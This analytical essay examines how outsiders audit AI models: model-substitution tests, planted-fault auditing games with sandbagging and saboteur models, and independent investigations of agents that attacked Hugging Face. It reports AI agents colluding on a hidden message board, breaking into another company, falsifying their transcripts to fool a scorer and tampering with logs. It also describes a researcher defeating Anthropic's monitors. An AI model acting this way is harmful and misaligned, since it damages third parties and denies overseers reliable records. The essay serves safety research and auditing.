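Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, said "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that testers then noticed that it differed from the version Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the customised version gave consistently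 longer and more heavily formatted answers, with many emoticons. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Whether this was deception is arguable. Heise called it cheating, while LMArena said that Meta had interpreted its policy differently from what it expected, and Meta had printed the word "experimental". The question hardly matters to someone choosing a model, because the score, though real, belonged to a model they couldn't get.

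Outsiders could compare the two versions because Meta had released Maverick's weights. A closed model usually has no public copy to compare. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the general problem that a model's name doesn't identify which configuration a safety claim is about, although people assume it does.

Statistical tests can help by comparing the answers from two interfaces to estimate whether the same model produced them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent 25 prompts to each of two sources and collected about ten answers per prompt. They counted how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. Let a be the average agreement among answers from the first source, b the average among answers from the second, and c the average between answers from different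 sources. The test statistic is a + b − 2c, which should be near zero if both sources serve the same model and larger if answers agree more within each source than between them.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of known alterations, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. A harder version compared characters instead of tokens. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected a swap between two Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

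Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. They set the false alarm rate at about 1% and flagged 11 services, far more than chance would produce. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A flagged company may have compressed the model or got a setting wrong, so a flag doesn't establish dishonesty. Liang co-founded one of the companies tested, Together AI, and all its services passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that the company didn't see the results before publication.

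A provider that substitutes another model for only some requests is much harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a different model answers 20% of requests, this kind of test flags the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it flags an honest one. The study also found that differences in the software used to run a model can produce false results.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, does better on partial swaps. For each answer, it calculates how improbable the text is under the claimed model, subtracts the improbability expected of that model's own answers, and divides by the standard deviation. It first adjusts for the randomness setting, which varies among honest providers, and then counts the answers that score above 3. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In trials comparing the two methods,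 an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, caught none of the 10% swaps.

The detection rates below are for 200 requests to a service claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, a public model, under ordinary user settings.

| Model secretly answering some requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
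| A smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most relevant to an auditor who suspects a developer of testing one checkpoint and releasing another, since the two would be closely related models served by the same company. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which an outside evaluator of a closed model usually lacks.

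*CertClaim* (2026), a paper on AI coding services, argues that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers or fail to detect when a close relative has replaced the claimed model, and that adjusting the threshold can't fix both problems. It proposes that a claim should cover a stated set of permitted deployments, and that the auditor should check whether any of them explains the evidence. For closed models, it uses the developer's own service as the reference. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that has changed the model itself.

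Gao and colleagues' test needs only a model's answers, so an evaluator could, at little expense, save a few hundred from the version tested before release and later compare them with answers from the public product. This would probably reveal whether the developer had substituted a different model. The test would also detect harmless changes, such as new standing instructions, so a difference would be a reason to ask the developer what had changed, but not enough to accuse it of a substitution.

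None of this helps if the provider alters individual answers during the test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) studied audits of whether a model treats groups of people equally, and found that changing a few answers may be enough to hide unfairness. The auditor's chance of catching this depends on how many answers the provider altered and how many the auditor can verify independently. If the provider alters 10 of 1,000 answers and the auditor verifies 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is about 40%. A 95% chance would require verifying about 260, and an auditor with access only to the provider's interface may not be able to verify any.

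### Searching for planted faults

It's hard to know how often auditors miss hidden faults in real models, because nobody has a list of the faults. Researchers get round this by planting a fault in a model and asking people who haven't been told what it is to look for it.

Several later experiments build on a game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it, and to conceal that this was its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but a 75% success rate means little without a false-alarm rate. A later game by Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also included harmless models to test whether auditors would accuse them.

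In that game, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been made, but it could compare them with a small model that it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, these auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but they couldn't train the models. In up to 160 person-hours, they caught one sandbagging model, missed the other, and flagged all three harmless ones. They recommended the sandbagging model they had missed as the only one of the five that they were confident should go into use.

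One of the models they flagged was functionally a copy of the harmless model that they were using for comparison. It looked larger from the outside, so they expected more of it, and its ordinary mistakes seemed deliberate. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a win.)

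In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. But their confidence that the model they had already caught was sandbagging fell below the threshold. They had run out of time to do the same training on the hacking test where that model underperformed. When the researchers did this after the game, the model's score rose by 35 percentage points.

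In the end, the auditors flagged one of the two sandbagging models and two-thirds of the harmless ones. Taken literally, those rates mean that a flagged model was less likely to be sandbagging than an unflagged one. But with only two sandbagging models, the true detection rate could be almost anywhere from 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say their game can't support quantitative estimates.

Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage the company's own work and two harmless. An automated agent ran tests on all five, generating about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs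 and below 50% for the other two.

The test was fairly easy, as the word "overt" in the title indicates. The researchers didn't train the saboteurs to evade the audit, and in one transcript a model refers to its "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". The auditor was a co-author who does the same job in the company's real audits, so he knew his tools and the base model unusually well.

The automated agent working alone found only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts when it read them individually, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. An outside auditor who receives a developer's average scores and summary, but not the transcripts, could therefore miss a model that had openly stated its intention to do harm.

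Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench is the largest of these experiments, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the audited model to continue.

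Tools that examine or alter a model's internals did worse than that. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which alters activations to make a model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

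Some internal tools did help in particular cases. One model was biased against regulating AI, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into patterns people can label, but in 15 with the tools that generate varied prompts.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an earlier automated auditor that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This was also an Anthropic project, so there is some risk that the same people designed both the auditor and its test.

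| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Planted faults found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK practice game, with simpler models | Transcripts and prompts | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| UK main game, first phase | The same, plus activations | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| UK main game, second phase | The same, plus training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic's overt saboteurs | Automated tests and human review | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
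| AuditBench, chat only | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% of runs | None included |
| AuditBench, best tool | Many varied prompts | 58.0% of runs | None included |

The faults differ too much between rows for this table to show that deeper access makes no difference. Only the two phases of the UK main game used the same models with different access, and the auditors were short of time to use the deeper access.

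### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they planted theirs with narrow, explicit training, which changes a small and interpretable part of the model. A fault that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might be more diffuse. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues note that their most successful method, training that restores a deliberately suppressed ability, may work less well on a model that underperforms without having been made to.

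A model trained directly to underperform can do so without writing out a plan, so its written reasoning doesn't reveal the underperformance. A model that starts underperforming on its own during a task might write out why, which would give an auditor who reads the reasoning a good chance of catching it. But it could also be harder to catch, because it might detect the auditor's methods and counteract them, which the deliberately trained models don't do.

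Auditors in a game also know that someone has probably planted a fault. In real audits, such faults may be rare, and if they are, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden fault, and that auditors catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, they would flag 9 with the fault and 99 without it. A developer who had seen a few false alarms might reasonably start to ignore the auditors' warnings.

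These experiments help rule out methods, since a method that fails on planted faults probably shouldn't reassure anyone about natural ones. They don't yet give a detection probability that an auditor could put in a report.

### The case for white-box access, and against it

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the general argument against relying on black-box tests. In May 2026, Apollo Research published a narrower argument with AVERI, based on evaluation awareness. Apollo says that recent models can recognise tests and sometimes behave better in them, and that their written reasoning reveals only some of this. Measuring the effect requires changing the model's reasoning or its activations, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow. Evaluators should therefore assume that awareness affects every black-box result, and should get the access they need to counter it.

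Apollo asks for the model's unedited reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer has a way to suppress evaluation awareness inside a model, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent. More generally, it wants them to have the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit directly from such access.

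One objection is that every extra person or system with access to a model's internals creates another way to steal its weights, which can't be recalled once stolen. Apollo replies that evaluators could work in protected, isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to researchers. By January 2026, such environments had been tried only on small systems, so the proposal does not yet fully answer the objection.

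A developer might also object that deeper access exposes trade secrets. A model's unedited reasoning could help a rival train its own model, and tools for steering a model's internals may be the result of years of research. Confidentiality agreements reduce that risk, but an evaluator who works for several developers will still remember what they learned at each one.

The best-supported objection is that the methods aren't ready. In the UK game, a probe (a simple detector trained on activations) correctly identified the sandbagging model that the auditors missed. The auditors didn't trust the probe enough to act on it, with some reason, since probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models. Apollo argues that a signal in the activations is harder to train away than one in the output. That may be right, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which training did defeat detectors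 of this kind. They also barred their own red team from trying this, so their results may overstate how well the probes work.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* suggests a less demanding use for probes, in which auditors would train one to predict, from the activations that govern a model's decisions, whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does reliably better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in the two settings. This doesn't show that the model does behave differently, but auditors can use it to judge how far to discount a clean result.

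The argument differs for each item on Apollo's list. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, and the most effective method in the UK game was fine-tuning on one example. A developer could offer both through a controlled interface without sharing the model's weights or activations. This would answer much of the security objection and wouldn't depend on immature methods for reading a model's internals. Access to activations seems useful mainly for letting outsiders check claims developers already base on them, such as Anthropic's 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview.

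Auditors who fine-tune a model through an interface still have to rely on the developer to train the right model and return the results unaltered, because they can't check either from outside the building.

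## Six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating an attack by its AI agents on another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under a contract with METR.

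OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents (models that work through long tasks using software tools) on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. This is impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents installed software through the same internal server, and on 8 July some of them started using it as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,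 largely hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Investigators would establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, try to trace the behaviour to the training that produced it, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, though a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

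OpenAI granted much less than the proposal asks for.

| METR's proposal | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents, but not of the internal model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 80 transcripts at first, about 1,300 in the end |
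| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since questions about training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The report calls the main model HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM, and that even its own researchers no longer had access. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the team couldn't test explanations by rerunning the model under different conditions. They couldn't find out, for example, whether HPIM would still have attacked Hugging Face if its instructions had said that no scorer would read its transcripts.

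The agreement limited the team to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement left out two questions in METR's proposal, which were whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

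OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the shared server on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts support the end date, but the team had no remit to check the start date and saw almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July to deal with the security problem, and said this erased the earlier messages. The team asked for and saw one transcript from before the switch. For the rest, it relied on OpenAI's statement that no critical steps were missing, which is in effect a written representation.

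Cotra recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, that the investigation started a week before OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference about the incident. OpenAI disclosed there that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team may therefore have accepted the dates without knowing how much had happened before and after them.

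The team had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure but could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. OpenAI paid no fee but gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. That amount alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

The team was free to describe the general terms of the visit, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is useful because the team would have had to change the statement if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the report describe the cut. But the statement covers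 only information the team had seen.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On 29 July the team began with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and 150,000 entries from the message board. It asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, OpenAI also supplied a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The team wrote in its first draft that it could draw no confident conclusions, because it didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

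OpenAI had found these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Security teams would normally investigate a break-in this way, but the resulting sample over-represents agents that did what OpenAI was already looking for.

On 3 August the team asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could say what was missing. OpenAI preferred to go ahead, since collecting everything would have taken substantially longer. The team returned on 5 and 6 August and measured how much was missing. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack, and the team could find the agent who wrote the message in its transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later found three more. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the team's transcripts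 held roughly 30% of the activity, with the rest coming from agents whose transcripts the team had never seen.

For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by searching the ExploitGym runs of 7–13 July for the message board's address. These overlapped with the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. This search required far less judgment about which agents mattered, and an outsider can tell from the search rule what it would miss.

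The new transcripts changed some of the findings. The team had thought PHASEONE, a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of an agent's name. That agent had organised hundreds of others and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The team also learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the team had published after the second visit, its report would have missed a central organiser and overstated how reliable the records were.

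On 14 August, after both sides had a figure for how much data was missing, OpenAI agreed to most of a proposal based on the one from 3 August. It may have agreed because of the figure, or it may have just needed the extra time to collect the data. Either way, an auditor is in a stronger position if they can say "we have 30% of this" rather than only that something might be missing.

### Tracing 100 messages

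To check the larger set, the team drew another 100 messages at random, excluding file transfers, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. It attributed another six to an agent in the set without finding the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or had a gap. It couldn't find the author of the remaining message.

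Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of it. In a sample of 100 messages, they found the author of 99 and the action behind 93. With a sample that size, the true shares could be about 94.5% to nearly 100% for authorship and about 86% to 97% for actions, both far above 30%.

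This check, like comparing a company's model list with its computing log, is most informative when the two records are independent, and here they were only partly so. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the message board, and the check started from messages on the same board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records. The team also found agents communicating elsewhere, for example by sharing files through an outside service. Its searches suggested that these channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages, but it could search only the transcripts it had.

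Hugging Face's records provide a way to check the transcripts without relying on OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details, and their transcripts match Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. Matching a random sample of the 17,600 actions to transcripts would be a stronger test, because it would measure how much of the attack the transcripts cover, while the message check measures only their coverage of the agents' conversation.

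### Records that the agents had altered

The agents under investigation had altered the evidence before the investigation began, whereas an auditor who doubts that a record is genuine usually suspects the audited party. The agents' reasoning shows that they were trying to fool a scorer they expected to read their transcripts. OpenAI hadn't set up such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

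By 11 July, some agents could make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. The team found clear evidence of falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed REAL and then paused, but the transcript shows the output SPOOFTEST and no pause.

All the cases the team found were small, obvious trials like this one. There were probably more than 96, since the AI classifier that searched for them missed several, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

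Wijk and colleagues can't rule out subtler falsifications, but they argue fairly well against them. Tampering that leaves no trace is much harder than these trials, and if agents had managed it, one would expect some transcripts to show attempts of middling quality. The team found none. The agents also discussed their methods quite openly in their written reasoning, and a search found no sign that they had tried to manipulate that reasoning to fool the scorer. An agent that had falsified a command would probably have mentioned it there, unless it was also trying to mislead people who might read its reasoning.

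It is harder to rule out that agents deleted parts of the transcripts the team read. Some agents edited or erased logs they could reach, but those logs didn't feed the transcripts. Others tried to force a reset of their computing environment, which would have wiped recent transcript entries. The team saw none of these attempts succeed, but a successful reset could have removed the evidence that an agent had caused it deliberately. The team's confidence that none succeeded comes mainly from the long series of failures that agents reported to each other on the board.

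Agents could also have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. OpenAI has said that by 19 July they had administrator rights over the system on which the server ran. The team thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important, because the attempts to delete messages that it found in the transcripts all failed, and the agents had little reason to delete any. But it had no transcripts of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so it couldn't look for deletions at the time when they would have been easiest.

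Searching the copy for messages that the transcripts show agents posting would help detect deletions. Tracing messages back to transcripts misses them, because a deleted message can't appear in a sample of the messages that remain. For another purpose, the team had compiled a partial list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, compared with a little over 70,000 messages and files in the copy. Wijk and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to failed attempts to post and partly to double counting, which is probably right. But deleted messages would add to the same excess, and checking a random sample of the unmatched messages would show whether there were any.

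### GPT-5.6 Sol as the investigators' assistant

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300. The team therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which was too much for three people to check properly.

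Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the team asked another Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the earlier account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

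The team also considered whether Sol was lying. In the attack, Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about this might have made it more likely to side with them again. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the researchers don't believe Sol deceived them but can't confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" in a social media post that Axios quotes.

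If Sol overlooked or withheld something, the errors would be in its findings that something rarely or never happened. When Sol reports that a particular agent wrote a particular message, it can point to the place in the transcript for a person to check. It can't do that when it reports that it searched 1,300 transcripts and found nothing. Several of the more reassuring findings are of this second kind, including that agents rarely tried to deceive people and that they never succeeded in deleting a message.

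In an early search for deception, Sol missed all the falsified commands, and it still missed several in a later search designed to find them. A more systematic test of how much Sol misses would be to insert known cases of deception into the transcripts, much as researchers have planted faults in models, and count how many Sol reports.

Critics asked whether the team could have used another company's model as well. Such a model would be less likely to miss the same things as Sol or to favor copies of Sol. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor, but a model with public weights could run on OpenAI's machines. Comparing the two models on even 50 transcripts would have given some idea of how much the conclusions depended on Sol.

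Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that nobody could have completed a similar investigation in six days without AI. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work. It let them process 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and 400 million on the third.

### What the team established

The account of what the agents did is fairly reliable, because messages and transcripts from many agents support it. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the time. It then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and its estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes. Some other estimates may be off by hours, but the main sequence of events doesn't depend on them.

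The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. When the attack started, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. At least one agent refused on the grounds that the activity was malicious. Sol searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, but did find between three and six that considered doing so.

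The evidence about motive is less firm. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer. The Decoder had reported, before the investigation, that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Sol labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, but also an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The team had no time to check these labels carefully. The order of events is better evidence, because the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board, more than a day before they began the attack, so most of them didn't need to steal answers.

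OpenAI had added the question of whether ExploitGym contributed, and the team found that it did. Its impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, and the ExploitGym paper led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts. This is a plausible reading of the agents' reasoning, but the team couldn't say how much difference ExploitGym made without running HPIM on a version with no impossible tasks.

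The team also couldn't rule out that other models had played a small part, or that agents had deceived people in a few serious cases that the searches missed. It didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the attackers had got into the affected systems, whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. Those questions would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model.

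OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The outsiders didn't see it before publication and had no remit to check its claims, so they didn't confirm the company's account, although a reader of both reports could easily assume they had.

### Objections to the terms

Critics thought the investigation far too narrow. Agents had been misusing message boards since May and went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the team studied little more than one week. The team could not run experiments on the model behind most of the attack, and the agreement excluded the causes of the behaviour, which would be the most useful information for preventing another attack. One critic argued that the team should have withdrawn publicly instead of accepting these limits.

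The investigators respond that causes were out of scope, as the report states. They also stress that OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions, and twice invited them back to see more data. They call the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

METR's proposal allows for quick, narrow investigations, and this was a reasonable one. But it would set a poor precedent if developers came to treat six days and seven questions as enough for a serious incident. Investigators who would accept any terms have little leverage, but withdrawing would probably have been a mistake, because the public would have had only OpenAI's account of events and no outside estimate of how complete the records were.

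The criticism about independence is harder to answer. OpenAI could remove information, comment on drafts, and decide whether to let these or any other investigators return. Wijk and colleagues say they made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they add that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

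The team deserves credit for saying so, but readers can't correct for the effect because the footnote doesn't identify the judgment calls. It probably affected wording, emphasis and praise more than counts and dates, so the description of the visit as an excellent precedent deserves somewhat less weight. But the report describes its own weaknesses at length, including several that reflect badly on the terms OpenAI set, which suggests that the team didn't soften it much. If the team published a list of the changes it made after OpenAI's comments, readers could judge the effect for themselves.

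Some critics want the law to require developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, with the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have. Investigators would then have less reason to worry about whether a developer would invite them back.

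## Company-wide reviews and embedded assessors

The August investigation began with a known attack, but earlier in 2026 METR had tried to judge the risk at four companies before anything had visibly gone wrong. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and whether they could keep it going once people tried to stop it.

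METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) outlined a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and then combine the results into a view of the industry. This approach makes assessors less likely to overlook some of a company's models, since it includes those used only internally.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), an update for its supporters, explains that this means the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

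### What METR tested and what the companies told it

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI work was advancing. METR combined this with public documents and its own tests.

| Question | METR's own evidence | Evidence from the companies |
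|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure | Accounts of how staff used agents |
| Would they misbehave? | Cheating in METR's tests | Incidents that the companies reported privately or in system cards, details of training, and their own red-teaming |
| Could they get away with it? | Tests of models without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning, and an attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitors | Descriptions of monitoring, information about the models' architecture, and statements about training |

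The evidence about abilities is the strongest. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, skills that a rogue deployment would need in order to survive.

The evidence about monitoring is more mixed. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught them almost immediately. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to defeat such monitors, because on hard tasks the models have to write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read.

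That inference depends partly on what the companies told METR. One premise is that the architecture of each company's best model prevents it from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR could partly check this by measuring how the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning. Another premise is that the companies hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training might produce reasoning that reads well but leaves out what the model is really doing. An outsider can't easily check this claim because it covers months of training, and it could be true even if training had made the reasoning look legible by accident.

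METR also had to rely on the companies to identify their most capable models and to report incidents. If a company kept an incident quiet, the agents would have looked less inclined to misbehave than they were. That could undermine the reassuring part of METR's conclusion, along with its statement that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It wouldn't undermine the alarming part, because METR had seen agents cheat in its own tests.

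The Hugging Face attack, four months after the assessment ended, fits METR's forecast that the risk would grow. It is weaker evidence of whether the judgment for February and March was right, because the companies had probably moved to newer models by July.

### Silent exits and quiet redactions

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish it, although it had needed a company's approval under some earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

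METR says in a footnote that any company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. If any company did withdraw, the published picture is probably too favourable, because a company with an alarming private report would have had the strongest reason to leave.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. The report opens with a statement that nothing important to the conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it notes. METR also says that it removed several interesting details and did not qualify the statement to reflect this. A reader who disagreed with METR about what was important would have no way to find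 out what those details were.

The report also avoids inviting comparisons between the companies. METR found that the quality of their monitoring varied, but a business choosing between two of them can't tell from the report whose monitoring was poor.

METR warns, as it did in its August report, that its need for good relationships with companies affected its choices, here including the silent-exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A commenter on the summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in March, but by October the companies needed evaluators too, because they had publicly promised to admit some.

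### The September pledges

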